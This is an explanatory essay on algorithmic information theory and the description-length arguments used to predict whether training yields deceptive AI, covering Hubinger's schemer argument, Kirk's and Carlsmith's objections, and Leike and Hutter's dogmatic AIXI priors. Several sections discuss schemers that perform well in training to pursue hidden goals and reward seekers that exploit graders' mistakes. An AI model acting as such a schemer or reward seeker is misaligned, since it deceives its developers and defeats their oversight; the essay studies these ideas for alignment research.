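# Common errors in informal description-length arguments about AI behavior

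## What is a description-length argument about AI behavior?

A description-length argument infers how likely something is from the number of bits needed to specify it. Such arguments draw on algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. The theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, use this measure to predict what a trained AI system will do, especially in situations its training did not cover.

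The prediction is hard because training adjusts a neural network's parameters until its outputs score well, and very different rules of behavior can score equally well. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes an experiment in which an agent was meant to learn to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so something other than the reward determined which one the agent learned. Machine-learning researchers call this the inductive bias of the training process. A description-length argument is a guess that, other things equal, the inductive bias favors the rule with the shorter description.

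### Programs and their lengths

Counting bits requires a fixed language, so the theory starts by choosing a reference machine, a universal computer that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. Its programs are strings of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine output x and stop. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) also requires programs to be self-delimiting, which means that the machine can determine from a program's own bits where the program ends. Choosing a different reference machine changes every K(x) by at most a fixed constant, though that constant may be large.

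A short program can print a string of a million zeros. It consists of a loop, an instruction to print 0, and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write. The whole program might be 100 bits long. A program can also print a record of a million fair coin tosses by containing the record in full, but that program is slightly more than a million bits long, and almost certainly no program is much shorter. This is because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, and each program prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in 2^k therefore has a program that saves more than k bits (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). For a million coin tosses, the chance that some program is more than 20 bits shorter than the record is below one in a million.

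A program for x can be much shorter if the machine also receives a related string y as input. The fewest bits that such a program needs is the conditional complexity of x given y, written K(x|y). Let y be the record of the million tosses and x the same record with heads and tails swapped. Describing x alone takes about a million bits, but describing it given y takes only the few bits needed for an instruction to swap every symbol. Extra input never raises the complexity by more than a constant, since a program can ignore it.

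A rule of behavior is a function from situations to actions. K is defined for strings, but Grünwald and Vitányi extend it to functions by taking the length of the shortest program that computes the function's value on any input. For neural networks, people usually use a looser measure, which Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls "re-writing simplicity". It is how long a program in a language like Python would have to be to do whatever the network does. People generally estimate this length by judgment, without writing the program.

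### From bits to odds

We can turn a program's length into a probability by choosing the program's bits at random. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) describes this as tossing a fair coin each time the reference machine reads a new bit from its program tape, to decide whether that bit is 0 or 1. A particular program of L bits comes up only if L tosses in a row match its bits, which has probability (1/2)^L, or 2^−L.

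Self-delimiting programs now earn their keep. The machine stops reading where a program ends, so no program is the opening stretch of a longer one, and a single run of tosses cannot produce two different programs. The probabilities of separate programs therefore add up, and their total stays at or below 1. (Solomonoff's first version lacked the condition, and Bédard shows that its sum is infinite.) The universal prior of x, also known as the Solomonoff prior, is the probability that a program written by coin tosses outputs x:

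P(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that output x, where |p| is the length of p.

The shortest program contributes 2^−K(x) to this sum. By the coding theorem, the whole sum P(x) exceeds that contribution by at most a constant factor, which is the same for every string. In principle, a string might have got most of its probability from many long programs instead, and *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* remarks that the result "was not obvious in advance". Bédard gives the example of a string with three programs of the minimal length and four that are one bit longer. Together they have five times the weight of a single shortest program, a difference of a little over two bits.

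If coin tosses determine the output directly, the two earlier strings, a million zeros and the mixed record, each have a probability of 2^−1,000,000. If coin tosses determine the program that produces the output, the zeros have a probability of at least 2^−100, while the mixed record's probability stays near 2^−1,000,000.

Each bit of difference in length changes the odds by a factor of two. Ten bits make a factor of 1,024, twenty bits a factor of about a million, and a hundred bits a factor with 31 digits, so people who argue this way care a lot about the size of a gap and not just its direction. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* frames the question as how many bits "underwater" developers are, that is, how far the inductive bias leans toward a model that deceives them. Hubinger thinks that a fairly simple intervention might make up a gap of 10 bits, while a gap of 10,000 bits, a factor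 with 3,011 digits, might call for fundamentally different training.

The universal prior also serves as an idealized way to predict. In the standard method, which Mark Xu's post *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes, a predictor that has seen 0101 compares the prior probabilities of 01010 and 01011, rescaled to sum to one. The post also points out that a program's weight does not depend on how long it runs, so a program that finishes immediately gets the same weight as one of equal length that needs a trillion years.

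### Adding up the parts

AI systems have parts, and arguments about them usually assign a length to each part and then add. The chain rule states when that is legitimate. Write K(x,y) for the length of the shortest program that outputs both x and y. Then

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to terms that grow only as fast as the logarithm of the lengths.

To output both strings, a program can run a shortest program for x and then a shortest program that turns x into y. It is harder to show that no joint program is shorter than this two-stage description by more than a logarithmic amount, a result Grünwald and Vitányi credit to Péter Gács (1974).

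The rule lets an author describe a system piece by piece and add up the lengths, provided the author counts only the bits each new piece needs beyond the pieces already described. Suppose that two systems share a component of a million bits and that, given this component, one system needs 300 more bits and the other 310. The shared million bits cancel, so the two descriptions differ by 10 bits. Much of the dispute over AI goals is about which things, such as a model's knowledge of the world, belong in the shared component.

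An argument that measures the description length of each part of a system separately and adds the lengths counts any overlap between the parts twice. The coin-toss record and its swapped copy each take about a million bits to describe, but so does the pair, because nearly everything in one is already in the other. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the overlap as K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the number of bits that two descriptions can share when given together.

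The logarithmic term arises because K(x) can be read off a shortest program for x but not off x itself, and writing down K(x) takes roughly log K(x) bits. If the second stage starts from the shortest program for x instead of from x, the error shrinks to a constant, and *The Informational Cost of Structure* (2026) states the rule in this form. For a component of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20 bits, which is negligible relative to the component's size but larger than a claimed advantage of 10 bits. Informal arguments rarely keep track of this term.

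### Proving that something is simple, or that it is not

No program computes K, and informal arguments are limited for the same reason. Suppose that some routine did compute K. A program could then use it to go through all strings in order until it found one with a complexity above 10,000 bits, and print that string. The program must contain the number 10,000, which takes fewer than 30 bits in self-delimiting form. If the routine and everything else take 2,000 bits, the complete program is about 2,030 bits long, yet it prints a string that supposedly has no program of 10,000 bits or fewer. This is a contradiction, so the routine cannot exist. A longer routine leads to the same contradiction, since replacing 10,000 with a large enough number adds only a few bits. Bédard presents this as a rigorous form of Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables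 or less", a phrase that itself has fewer than twenty syllables.

Running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far gives an upper bound on K(x). This bound never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). But there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and may yet print x. An ordinary file compressor also gives an upper bound, with less computation.

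Chaitin's theorem extends the limit from computation to proof. Instead of using the impossible routine, the program searches through every proof in a formal system until it finds one showing that a particular string has a complexity above some threshold, then prints that string. If the threshold exceeds the program's length, finding such a proof would produce the same contradiction. So for each sound system of axioms, there is a level of complexity that the system cannot prove any particular string exceeds, although all but finitely many strings do. Bédard illustrates this with a made-up figure. If the standard axioms of mathematics took 5,000 bits to state, most strings of 6,000 bits would have a complexity above 5,000, but the axioms would not suffice to prove it for any of them.

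Anyone can prove that a thing is simple by writing a short program for it and running it, but no general method proves that a thing is complex. To claim that behavior A is simpler than behavior B, an author needs a short program for A and some reason to believe that B has none. Very often, the reason is only that the author tried to think of a short program for B and failed.

Failure to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists. Each digit occurs about equally often in the first ten billion digits of π, so a code based only on digit frequencies needs more than 33 billion bits to transmit them, but a one-line formula can generate them all. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda offered money for the origin of five random-looking 160-bit strings that the US National Security Agency had supplied in the 1990s as seeds for widely used encryption standards.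 The strings were rumored to be hashes of English sentences. Hashing of this kind scrambles even a two-word phrase into 160 bits with no visible pattern, so a string's appearance is a poor guide to whether a short recipe produced it.

Failure to find a pattern in a string is stronger evidence that none exists when we know where the string came from. If it came from fair coin tosses, the counting argument makes it almost certain that no short program exists. Human values and the goals of an AI system don't come from coin tosses, so the counting argument doesn't justify the same confidence about them.

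### The argument in four steps

With these tools the usual argument about AI behavior is easy to set out.

1. Name two kinds of behavior that would do equally well in training.
2. Compare the lengths of their shortest descriptions.
3. Turn the difference into odds, at a factor of two per bit.
4. Assume that training produces behaviors with those odds.

For the agent in the video game, suppose that "go right" takes 40 bits to describe and "go to the coin" takes 50. The 10-bit difference gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of "go right", so we would predict that the agent will run past the coin. These lengths are made up, but published arguments have the same form, including Hubinger's case that training tends to produce schemers, which are models that behave well in training to further goals their developers did not intend.

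Any of the steps can fail while the others hold, and what the argument can still establish depends on which steps hold.

A kind of behavior may have an enormous number of members, but step one treats it as one thing with one length. Researchers also disagree about whether counting possible goals shows which ones training will produce.

The comparison in step two raises the most questions. One is whether the choice of language changes which behavior is simpler. Another is which parts of a description a model's knowledge of the world already supplies, so that only the conditional length of the rest should count. Estimates of the complexity of human values depend on both answers. Arguments about whole universes also raise the question of whether simple laws of physics make everything inside a universe simple.

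Step three calculates odds from description length alone, which doesn't measure how much computation is needed. A short description may pick out something that takes an immense search to find, and the shorter of two programs may be far slower, so it also matters whether a real system has the time and computing power to run the shorter program.

Step four is a claim about neural networks, and no theorem about coin tosses on a program tape can prove it. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* openly assumes it, but only for a scenario in which training ends at much the same simple solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger calls the actual biases of machine learning "really confusing". Carlsmith examines the same argument and does not assume that training selects a model with a probability proportional to its simplicity.

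## Does the choice of language change which behavior is simpler?

The length of a description depends on the reference machine, so a behavior that is simpler than another on one machine may be more complex on a different one. A theorem states that switching machines changes every length by at most a constant, and people who argue from description length often ignore the choice of machine for this reason. But an argument about AI behavior depends on the difference between two lengths, which may be much smaller than the constant.

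### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two reference machines. Since U is universal, it can imitate V once it has read a translator, a program that describes how V works. (A Python interpreter is a translator in this sense.) Let c be the length in bits of the shortest translator. If p is the shortest program that makes V output x, then U outputs x when it reads the translator followed by p. U may also have a shorter program for x, so

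K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The same argument with the machines swapped gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c′, where c′ is the length of the shortest translator in the other direction. Neither constant depends on x, because each translator works for every program. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently found this result, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008).

A 2,000-bit translator hardly matters if x is a billion bits long. But suppose behavior A is 30 bits shorter than behavior B on V, which gives A odds of about a billion to one. Moving to U can add up to c bits to A's length and take up to c′ bits off B's. With 2,000-bit translators each way, A could be anywhere from 4,030 bits shorter than B to 3,970 bits longer. The theorem only limits how much each length can change, and the two lengths can change by different amounts, so the constant need not cancel when we subtract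 one from the other.

Kolmogorov argued in 1965 that estimates from different "reasonable" machines should agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Even if translators are only hundreds of bits long, a 30-bit gap doesn't settle which behavior is simpler.

### Machines built to give a chosen answer

A contrived machine can make any string as simple as we like. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) takes a record of a million coin tosses and defines a machine that prints the record if the first bit of its program is 0. If the first bit is 1, the machine runs the rest of the program as an ordinary machine would. The new machine is universal, since it can run every ordinary program with one extra bit added. On this machine the record has a one-bit program and a probability above 1/2, whereas on the ordinary machine its probability is about 2^−1,000,000. The invariance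 theorem still holds, because the ordinary machine needs a translator to run the new machine's programs, and that translator has to contain the record, which makes it about a million bits long.

We can do the same to a behavior. In the video game with the coin, the made-up lengths were 40 bits for "go right" and 50 for "go to the coin", which gave odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of "go right". We can build a machine on which the single bit 0 produces "go to the coin" and every other program is one bit longer. "Go right" then takes 41 bits and "go to the coin" takes 1, so the odds are about a trillion to one in favor of "go to the coin". The ordinary machine can imitate this one with a translator only slightly longer than 50 bits, so reversing a small gap doesn't take a very strange machine.

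*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives a less blatant example. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. In a language with a basic instruction for "ten zeros, then ones", the second program would be shorter. Predictors that use these two languages can therefore disagree about what comes after ten zeros. Neth calls the odd languages "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. A model that behaves well during training and differently afterwards follows the same pattern as the ten zeros followed by ones. Calling such a model more complex than one that always behaves well requires a reason to prefer languages like Python.

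Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state the difficulty more generally in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. For any probability distribution, there is a code that gives the most likely strings the shortest descriptions, so any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity.

Müller tried to find a principled way to rule out contrived machines. The machine with the built-in record needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs a million extra bits to imitate it, so perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate on other machines. Müller made this precise with a random walk. The walk starts at any universal machine, which receives a random bit. From then on it behaves like some other machine, which receives the next random bit, and so on. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine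 in the long run, those shares could serve as weights, and averaging over all machines would give a probability that doesn't depend on the choice of machine.

No such long-run shares exist for the set of all universal machines. Müller constructs an endless sequence of universal machines in which the i-th machine turns into the next after i random bits, unless all i bits are zeros. A walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 28% chance of moving along the sequence forever and never coming back. Some restricted families of machines do have stable long-run shares, but someone has to choose the family.

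Müller also gives a reason to expect other attempts to fail. We could describe the state of a gas as a string that lists the particles' positions first or their velocities first. A computable renaming of strings converts either encoding into the other but changes which states have short programs, and no fact about computation makes one encoding the right one.

Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from an agreed reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that this just moves the choice to the reference machine. Putting a prior over the machines doesn't help much either, because mixing over all universal machines gives the same class of priors as picking one (*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, 2026).

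### Does more data make the choice irrelevant?

The standard reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that it affects only predictions from short sequences, and that we can lengthen a short sequence by putting everything we already know in front of it. A theorem supports this reply for prediction. When the universal prior predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine raises this bound by at most a fixed amount. If a poor choice of language puts the true hypothesis 2,000 bits behind a rival, then 2,000 observations that are each twice as likely under the true hypothesis close the gap.

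Neth accepts the convergence but doubts that anyone can use it. It holds for universal priors, which no program can compute. A usable method has to approximate them, and different computable approximations do not always converge.

Arguments about AI behavior face a more direct problem. Data close the gap only if they are more likely under one hypothesis than under the other, and these arguments assume that the two behaviors do equally well in training. A million more levels with the coin at the right-hand edge would not change the odds that the choice of language set between "go right" and "go to the coin". Moving the coin would show which behavior the system learned, but then we would no longer need the argument. The reply therefore works for predicting more of the same data, but not for predicting what a system will do in situations the data don't cover.

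Leike and Hutter show how badly the choice of language can affect an agent whose actions determine what data it sees. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter defined in 2000. It puts a universal prior on all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), they construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against this environment, because the normal environment would produce the same data.

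Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the designer of the prior picks a small number ε. While the agent obeys, it assigns probability 1/(1+ε) to the threatening environment and ε/(1+ε) to the normal one. Disobeying earns nothing in the threatening environment and at most 1 in the normal one, so its expected reward is below ε. The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects more than ε from obeying. If ε is 0.001, an expected reward of a thousandth of the maximum is enough to make it obey.

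Suppose that the task is to predict bits and that the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior also gets a third of them right and does worse than random guessing. (An agent that cares only about its next reward escapes, since no threat about the future affects it.)

Requiring translators to be short doesn't reliably exclude such priors. With ε at 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic one, the translator has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, but a policy like "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe.

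Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. The same is true of Legg–Hutter intelligence, a measure that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. If the machine is chosen suitably, an agent that does nothing scores within any chosen margin of the maximum. More exploration reduces the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. But Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent with a guarantee of eventual success has to take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

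*Realism about the external world* (2026) takes the stricter position that a result counts as a prediction only if it is the same on every universal machine. By that standard, a 30-bit gap in description length between two behaviors that fit the same training data does not support any prediction.

### A short phrase is not a short program

Most informal arguments compare the lengths of two behaviors' English descriptions without specifying a reference machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Occam's Razor* explains the problem using a joke by the novelist Robert Heinlein that the simplest explanation of anything is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The sentence is short because speaker and listener already share the concept of a witch. We could shorten it further by agreeing to call the whole explanation "Fnord!", but that would only move the complexity into the agreement.

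The essay's other example is explaining thunder. To most people, "Thor was angry" is much easier to grasp than Maxwell's equations, because people have a built-in understanding of anger but not of calculus. However, a program that simulates Maxwell's equations is far shorter than one that simulates an intelligent, emotional mind.

The witch explanation also fails because it doesn't compress the data. If the data are 0101010101, the full message has to be "the witch made the sequence come out 0101010101", which still contains all the data and adds a claim about the witch. An explanation shortens the full message only if it saves more bits in the rest of the message than it takes to state.

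In the video game, "go to the coin" is only two words longer than "go right". A program for "go right" can hold down one button. A program for "go to the coin" has to find a coin among the pixels and steer toward it, and the English phrase leaves that to the reader. My made-up lengths of 40 and 50 bits are therefore probably much too close together for an ordinary programming language.

One reader, in a comment under *occams razor*, objects that English is a good choice of language. The Norse lived among people and animals that caused many of the things around them, so a language with short words for agents contained useful information about their surroundings. On this view, Thor was a reasonable guess, and investigation refuted it rather than the razor. I think this is right about the Norse, and the theory allows English. But the objection works because the world the Norse wanted to predict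 had shaped their language. Someone who uses English to predict what training will produce needs a similar reason to think that behaviors with short English descriptions are easy to learn in training.

### When the decoder is a language model

A large language model supplies much of what the English phrase leaves out. When it is asked to answer as a cautious tax lawyer would, it produces behavior that would take an enormous program to write from scratch. A 25-token instruction (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads) takes about 415 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so the behavior has a short description when the model is the decoder.

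In a framework that fits this case, Ebtekar and colleagues measure how accessible information is by the length of the shortest string that leads to it from an "information vantage point", meaning everything one already has. A string that leads to *Hamlet* can be the whole play, a compressed file, a one-line command that downloads it, or just the title, for someone who knows the play by heart or can look it up. They propose that a predictor should favor what is accessible from its vantage point, and they give up on simplicity in any absolute sense. Similarly, according to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff found an objective universal machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information.

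The invariance theorem still applies, but it is no longer much help. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up to 16 trillion bits to write down, and a bare machine may need a translator about that long to interpret the prompt. Few of the behaviors people compare differ in description length by nearly that much.

The right decoder depends on the question the description lengths are meant to answer. A finished model is the right one for measuring how much a user must type to get a behavior out of it, but not for predicting which behavior training from random parameters will produce, because the finished model doesn't exist when training begins. Further training of an existing model is an intermediate case. It can build on what the model has already learned, but SGD changes the model's parameters, not its prompt, so a behavior that is easy to prompt for isn't necessarily easy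 to train in.

A prompt also doesn't fully specify a behavior. Two models may respond to "be helpful" in quite different ways, so the same 10 or 20 bits of text describe two behaviors. Comparing the lengths of two prompts makes sense only for a fixed model, and even then the result partly reflects which behaviors people often write about.

### Code length and parameter count

Carlsmith distinguishes two senses in which a network's algorithm can be simple. Re-writing simplicity depends on the length of equivalent code in a language like Python, so the choice of language can change the result. It also assumes that the network implements something more abstract than itself, since otherwise the "re-written" program would be a copy of the network. Parameter simplicity depends on how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith admits that it is unclear how to measure this,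 but often prefers it because it doesn't require translating the algorithm into an arbitrary language and because it concerns a resource that SGD has to work with.

A behavior that is simple to write in Python can be complex to encode in a network's parameters, and vice versa. Python can repeat an operation a thousand times with one extra line, while a network with a fixed stack of layers may need separate parameters for each repetition. A network can learn to recognize faces, but nobody knows a short Python program that does this. Parameter simplicity is still relative to a language, namely the network's architecture, but training actually uses that language, whereas Python is only convenient for the person making the argument.

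Carlsmith suspects that people discussing simplicity often assume "simplicity realism" without saying so. This is the view that simplicity is an objective property which every measure tracks imperfectly. If it were true, the choice between Python and parameters would matter less, since both would approximate the same thing. Carlsmith grants that different measures often agree, but notes that this could have many explanations and doesn't assume realism. One possible explanation is that people designed most programming languages for similar tasks, and so made similar things easy to write in them.

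Agreement between ordinary languages is still useful, whatever explains it. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) expresses the hope that the constants between "natural" programming languages are small, which would make K nearly independent of the choice among them. If one thing is simpler than another by more than the combined length of the translators in both directions, it stays simpler when the language changes. For example, a million zeros are simpler than a million coin tosses in any language that anyone would use. If Kolmogorov was right about hundreds of bits, the 10,000-bit gap that worries Hubinger would also survive a change of ordinary language, while the 10-bit gap might not. But this reasoning covers only languages that people write in, so it doesn't show that even the larger gap would survive a change to a network's parameters.

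## What does a model's knowledge of the world make free?

A short prompt can describe a complicated behavior to a language model because the model already contains most of the description. Similarly, one part of an AI system can shorten the description of another. A system that understands what its developers want has some representation of it in its parameters. If the system also pursues what they want, describing its goal may take only the few bits needed to point to that representation. Hubinger's argument that schemers are simpler than aligned models depends heavily on whether we count those few bits or the whole objective.

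### Hubinger's sum

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger assumes that training will be so varied and demanding that any model that does well in it fully understands what the developers want. Hubinger compares three kinds of model that could do well in such training. An internally aligned model contains the training objective itself as its goal. A corrigibly aligned model contains a pointer, in effect an instruction to find out from its world model what the developers want and then do that. A schemer has some unrelated long-term goal and does well in training to further that goal.

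Hubinger then treats each model as three components and adds up their lengths:

length of the model = world model + optimizer + goal.

The optimizer is the procedure that finds ways to achieve the model's goal. All three kinds of model need to understand the world and to plan, so Hubinger treats their world models and optimizers as equally long, with only their goals differing in length. The internally aligned model needs the full training objective. The corrigibly aligned model needs the shortest pointer that leads to the right thing in every training situation. The schemer needs only the shortest goal that concerns the long term, such as "paperclips" or "gold coins".

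Suppose the training objective takes a million bits to write out and the schemer's goal takes 2,000. The schemer is then 998,000 bits shorter than the internally aligned model. A more complicated objective would lengthen the aligned models but not the schemer, so Hubinger concludes that simplicity favors schemers once the objective is complicated enough.

A listener at the talk thought that a schemer had to be the more complex model because it has its own goal and must also understand the training process. Hubinger replied by distinguishing a network's weights, which training sets, from its activations, the temporary values it computes for each input. A schemer can work out what training rewards each time it runs. This takes some computation, but the answer then appears in its activations and its weights don't have to contain it.

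### Counting the objective once

Hubinger's sum adds three separate lengths, whereas the chain rule makes each length conditional on the parts already described. With W for the world model, O for the optimizer and G for the goal,

K(W,O,G) = K(W) + K(O|W) + K(G|W,O), up to logarithmic terms.

Hubinger's own assumption limits how large the last term can be. If every successful model fully understands the training objective, then its W contains the objective, or at least enough to compute it. A program for the internally aligned model can therefore write out W and copy the relevant part into the place where the goal belongs, without spelling out the objective a second time. The copying instruction and the address of that part might take 100 bits. The million bits of the objective itself are already in W, which the schemer has too.

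A real network can't copy the objective so compactly, because each copy takes up its own parameters. The million-bit figure could therefore be right if we measure simplicity by the number of parameters. Hubinger, however, uses re-writing simplicity, and by that measure a second copy adds almost no complexity. Even in a network, training could avoid the second copy by connecting the existing representation to the model's actions. This would produce a corrigibly aligned model, so we should compare the schemer's goal with a pointer to that representation.

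Hubinger agrees that a pointer is shorter than the whole objective but expects a good one to be long. A duckling takes the first thing it sees to be its mother, which fails if a human is there when it hatches. An AI system might likewise learn to follow whatever is stored on a certain computer, whatever a certain person says, or whatever the person in a certain chair says. These rules usually give the same answer, and training corrects a wrong one only when its answer differs from the right one's. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, an earlier presentation of the argument, gives the example of a model that should protect swans but has a pointer only to white ones. Training can't correct the pointer until a black swan appears. A pointer that is right in every case needs enough bits to rule out every similar but wrong pointer.

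### Kirk's dilemma

In a comment under *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Robert Kirk objected that a schemer needs to know the training objective as well, since it can't do well in training otherwise. If only the schemer's world model specifies the objective, because the aligned model keeps it in the goal, then the schemer's world model is longer and the two world models don't cancel. If both world models specify the objective, the aligned model's goal can simply refer to it, which should take about as many bits as the schemer's reference to paperclips. The schemer's total description isn't much shorter than the aligned model's in either case.

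Hubinger replied in a later exchange that a schemer does not need a pointer to the training objective in its weights, because it can build one at runtime. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to do well in training, and every capable model can already do the planning needed to reach that conclusion. An aligned model has no further goal from which to derive the pointer, so its weights must contain the pointer from the start.

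Kirk was not satisfied and asked why, if a schemer can build a pointer from the knowledge in its world model, an aligned model can't use the same knowledge. After a conversation with Hubinger, Kirk accepted Hubinger's position and stated the two assumptions behind it. The first is that simplicity alone determines the outcome of training, whatever path training takes. The second is that the world model is very simple, possibly just a model of physics, and that the optimizer does all the difficult computation at runtime.

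Suppose a model's world model simulates particles, and its goal is for there to be as much hydrogen as possible. Before it answers a question, it simulates what would follow from each answer it could give. In the simulations where it gives a bad answer, the computer that holds its parameters changes them, and the distant future contains less hydrogen than it does after a good answer. The model therefore gives a good answer, without needing a concept of training, reward or developers. A model with the goal of doing what its developers want would need a test that takes a simulated arrangement of particles and returns how far the developers got what they wanted. The weights would have to encode that test, because the laws of physics don't include it.

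Kirk's dilemma fails for a model like this because its world model has no existing concept of the objective that an aligned goal could refer to. But then "gold coins" and "paperclips" don't have short descriptions either, since each needs a test that finds coins or paperclips among particles. Hubinger's reply works best for goals like hydrogen, which are simple in terms of physics, and not for the everyday goals in the talk.

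Existing networks seem to have learned many concepts already. Carlsmith observes in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, that models like GPT-4 seem able to represent "honesty", "helpfulness" and "reward". Kirk's original objection still holds for a model with such concepts, and the schemer's advantage shrinks to the difference in length between two pointers.

### Could an aligned model work out its goal at runtime too?

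Kirk also suggested giving the aligned model the goal "do what the training process incentivizes" and letting it work out the details at runtime. Both models would then work out the same details, the schemer because performing well in training serves its goal and the aligned model because performing well in training is its goal. Kirk thought such a goal needn't be much longer than an arbitrary long-term one for a model that understands its own situation.

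This is plausible if the world model already has a concept of the training process, because the goal is then one more pointer. In a world model that consists only of physics, "the training process" must be defined in terms of particles, and the runtime derivation doesn't provide that definition. A model that has training as its goal must be able to identify training, whereas the hydrogen maximizer obeys it without identifying it.

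Hubinger doubts that reward is easy to point to, even in a richer world model. "The reward" could mean the mathematical value of the reward function or the state of certain transistors, and such things tend to take many bits to specify in terms of the model's surroundings. Hubinger expects the simplest pointer to refer to something more familiar to the model, such as humans.

Runtime reasoning adds some description length to a network because the circuits that carry it out take up parameters, as Hubinger has agreed in discussion. But storing the conclusions instead of the circuits wouldn't necessarily make the network simpler, just as memorizing all its training data wouldn't. In Kirk's proposal, both models need much the same circuits, so most of this added length cancels when the two are compared.

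Even if "do what training rewards" has a short description, a model with that goal isn't what developers want, because it will exploit graders' mistakes. Carlsmith distinguishes reward seekers from models that pursue the goal their developers specified, and Hubinger regards reward seekers as undesirable too, though easier to deal with than schemers. A short pointer to reward would make schemers less likely relative to reward seekers. To compare schemers with aligned models, we still need the length of a pointer to what the developers intended.

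### Objectives that cost little once the world model is there

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues, explicitly uses the conditional measure. The relevant complexity is roughly "description complexity given a good world model", because schemers and aligned models both need such a model. By this measure, the case for expecting schemers depends much more on what the developers are training for.

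In pre-training, the first and longest stage of a large language model's training, the objective is to predict the next token. Predicting text well takes an enormous amount of knowledge about the world, but that knowledge belongs to the world model. The goal itself adds only an instruction to minimize prediction error, which the authors consider almost trivial to encode. They conclude that the prediction goal is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, so a model that really aims to predict has little or no disadvantage against a schemer.

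They don't extend this to the goal "satisfy human preferences", which they think stays complex even with a perfect world model, because the model needs a rule for computing preferences from basic facts about the world. A pointer is shorter than such a rule, but specifying where human preferences are in the world model may still take many bits.

Carlsmith is puzzled that Hubinger considers prediction error much simpler than reward. His puzzlement is reasonable, because the training process computes both numbers. If a good world model lets one of them be specified with few additional bits, there should be a specific reason why it doesn't do the same for the other.

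The prediction goal also requires bits that are easy to overlook. A predictor needs some rule that connects the state of the world to the data it will see, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this rule the predictor's "camera". Many rules fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere, so a model needs bits to select one. The simplest rule may be to consider every possible source of the data, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* aims to exclude sources inside simulations, which takes extra bits. A schemer doesn't need these bits because it can infer at runtime which rule its trainers have in mind.

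However, the schemer needs a camera for its own goal. To maximize paperclips, it must tell how many there are in any state of the world. The paper therefore compares the two cameras, which is much fairer than comparing a fully written-out objective with the word "paperclips". It advises developers to collect training data in the most straightforward way possible so that the predictor's camera is short.

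A condition on a model's behavior can be stored in the prompt or in the weights. When a user's prompt asks for the words of a careful and helpful assistant, the prompt contains the condition, so the weights don't have to. But developers can also train the condition in with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model toward answers that people rate highly. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Making inner alignment as easy as possible* that the model then has to encode the condition internally. A complicated condition could take longer to describe than a schemer's simple goal, and a model with that goal can infer whatever condition earns a high reward.

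### How long is a pointer?

Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of what a schemer saves, the first for representing a concept from scratch. He assumes that a model has a trillion parameters, that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that there are at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average. If honesty takes no more than that, a schemer whose goal takes one parameter saves at most 999,999 by leaving honesty out of its goal, about a millionth of the model's capacity. Honesty could take more than the average, but Carlsmith considers the figure conservative, and 10,000 concepts is few compared with the roughly 500,000 words in a large English dictionary.

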